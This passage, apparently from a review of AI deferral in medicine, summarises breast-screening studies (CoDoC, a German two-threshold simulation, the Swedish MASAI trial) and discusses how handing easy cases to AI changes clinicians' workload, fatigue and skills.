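The largest tests of dividing work between AI and clinicians have been in breast screening. In many programs, two radiologists read each mammogram, which creates a heavy workload to reduce and provides a second opinion for comparison.

Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC, which learns from past cases when to accept an AI model's opinion and when to follow the usual clinical workflow. On data from a British screening program, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading with arbitration, at the same false-negative rate, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The test used past cases, so CoDoC did not decide any patient's care, and Google DeepMind described the setting as "hypothetical."

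Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a two-threshold system using mammograms from eight German screening sites. If an exam scores below the lower threshold, the AI labels it normal and no radiologist reads it. A radiologist reads the rest without seeing the AI's result. If the radiologist calls an exam normal but it scored above the upper threshold, a "safety net" raises a warning.

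At two sites that had supplied no training data, the AI alone was worse than the average radiologist in both sensitivity (84.6% against 87.2%) and specificity (91.3% against 93.4%). When the two were combined, the AI correctly labeled 63.0% of exams as normal, and sensitivity was 2.6 points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than for the radiologist alone. A single radiologist working with the AI would miss about 102 of every 1,000 cancers, instead of 128. A model that is worse than radiologists on average can evidently still be better on the cases it classifies with high confidence.

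The simulation made the favorable assumptions that the radiologist always accepted the safety net's warning and decided the referred exams exactly as in the original screening. The researchers chose this design to avoid modeling how people react to AI, so the simulation cannot show whether reactions like those in the survey would reduce the gain. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so a cancer missed by both original readers was not counted, whether or not the AI would have caught it. Vara, the company that developed the system, funded the study.

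The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. The AI gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, exams scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious findings on the images.

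In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported 338 cancers found among 53,043 women screened with AI support and 262 among 52,872 screened without it. Radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI support, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 they made without it. There were more recalls for further tests with AI (1,110 compared with 1,027), but false positives did not increase significantly.

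The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The rate ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which rules out the 20% increase that the trial had set as its limit but does not establish a decrease. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

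Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so many of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have needed treatment. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

| Study | Design | Reduction in clinicians' work | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Did the AI decide real cases alone? |
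|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | Past British cases | 66% | Same share as double reading | Same share as double reading | No, only in simulation |
| Leibig and colleagues | Simulation on German exams | 63.0% of exams not read | 89.8% of screen-detected cancers, against 87.2% for one radiologist | 10.2%, against 12.8% | No, only in simulation |
| MASAI | Randomized trial in Sweden | 44.2% fewer readings | 338, against 262 | 82 interval cancers, against 93 | No, at least one radiologist read every exam |

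The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a hospital can use AI to concentrate readings on the cases with the highest risk. It is only indirect evidence for abstention, because the AI never decided a case by itself. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from the allocation of readings.

Other studies come closer to automatic decisions. In the Swedish trial *ScreenTrustCAD*, AI and radiologists read the same mammograms, and AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, interval 0.93 to 1.04), according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Outside breast screening, Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which a system diagnosed retinopathy without a specialist checking its result. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and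 a specificity of 90.7%. Neither trial tested what happens to the cases that an AI hands over to clinicians.

How a program uses the AI also affects where the work ends up. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude that triage consistently halves radiologists' workload, but that replacing the second reader with AI may just move the work to arbitration. A larger trial in England will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

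### Fatigue and a caseload of hard cases

Deferral changes the mix of cases a reviewer sees as well as the number. Radiologists in screening programs read hundreds of images a week, most of them without signs of cancer (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). If an AI removes 63% of exams as normal without removing any cancers, cancer becomes 2.7 times as common in the remaining exams. A starting rate of 6 cancers per 1,000 exams would rise to about 16 per 1,000.

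Accuracy could rise or fall. Readers would have more time for each exam, and a higher proportion of cancers might keep them alert. But the easy exams gave them short breaks from hard decisions and regularly reminded them what normal looks like. The screening studies can't show whether accuracy would improve, because CoDoC and Leibig and colleagues used decisions that radiologists had made with the ordinary mix of cases, and the radiologists in MASAI still read every exam. In the survey by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when there was no AI (1.17), but each saw only nine cases.

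When AI removes the easy cases, clinicians save less time than the number of cases removed suggests. If an obviously normal exam takes 30 seconds and any other exam takes 90, removing 63% of exams, all of them obviously normal, saves only 36% of the reading time. A deferral budget measured in cases would therefore give clinicians far too much work if it were based on the average time per exam before the AI was introduced.

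The evidence on fatigue is thin. Sánchez states that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, but cites no study of clinicians reviewing deferred cases. The overworked radiologist mentioned earlier is a single example and doesn't provide an estimate of the effect. Even a modest effect would change how many cases a clinic should defer. If a reviewer in the running example misses 10% of diseased patients in the first 100 reviews of group B and 30% after that, with no false alarms, each early review lowers the cost by 0.26 and each later one raises it by 0.06, so the clinic should stop at 100 reviews even if the reviewer has time for more.

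Clinicians' skills may also fade over months. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors began to use AI routinely, and their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in procedures without it then fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods without randomization, so something else may have caused the decline. But a deferral system relies on this unaided skill, because clinicians must decide alone when the model abstains. A reviewer's error rates from before the system was introduced may be out of date within a year, and so may the break-even points calculated from them for every group of patients.
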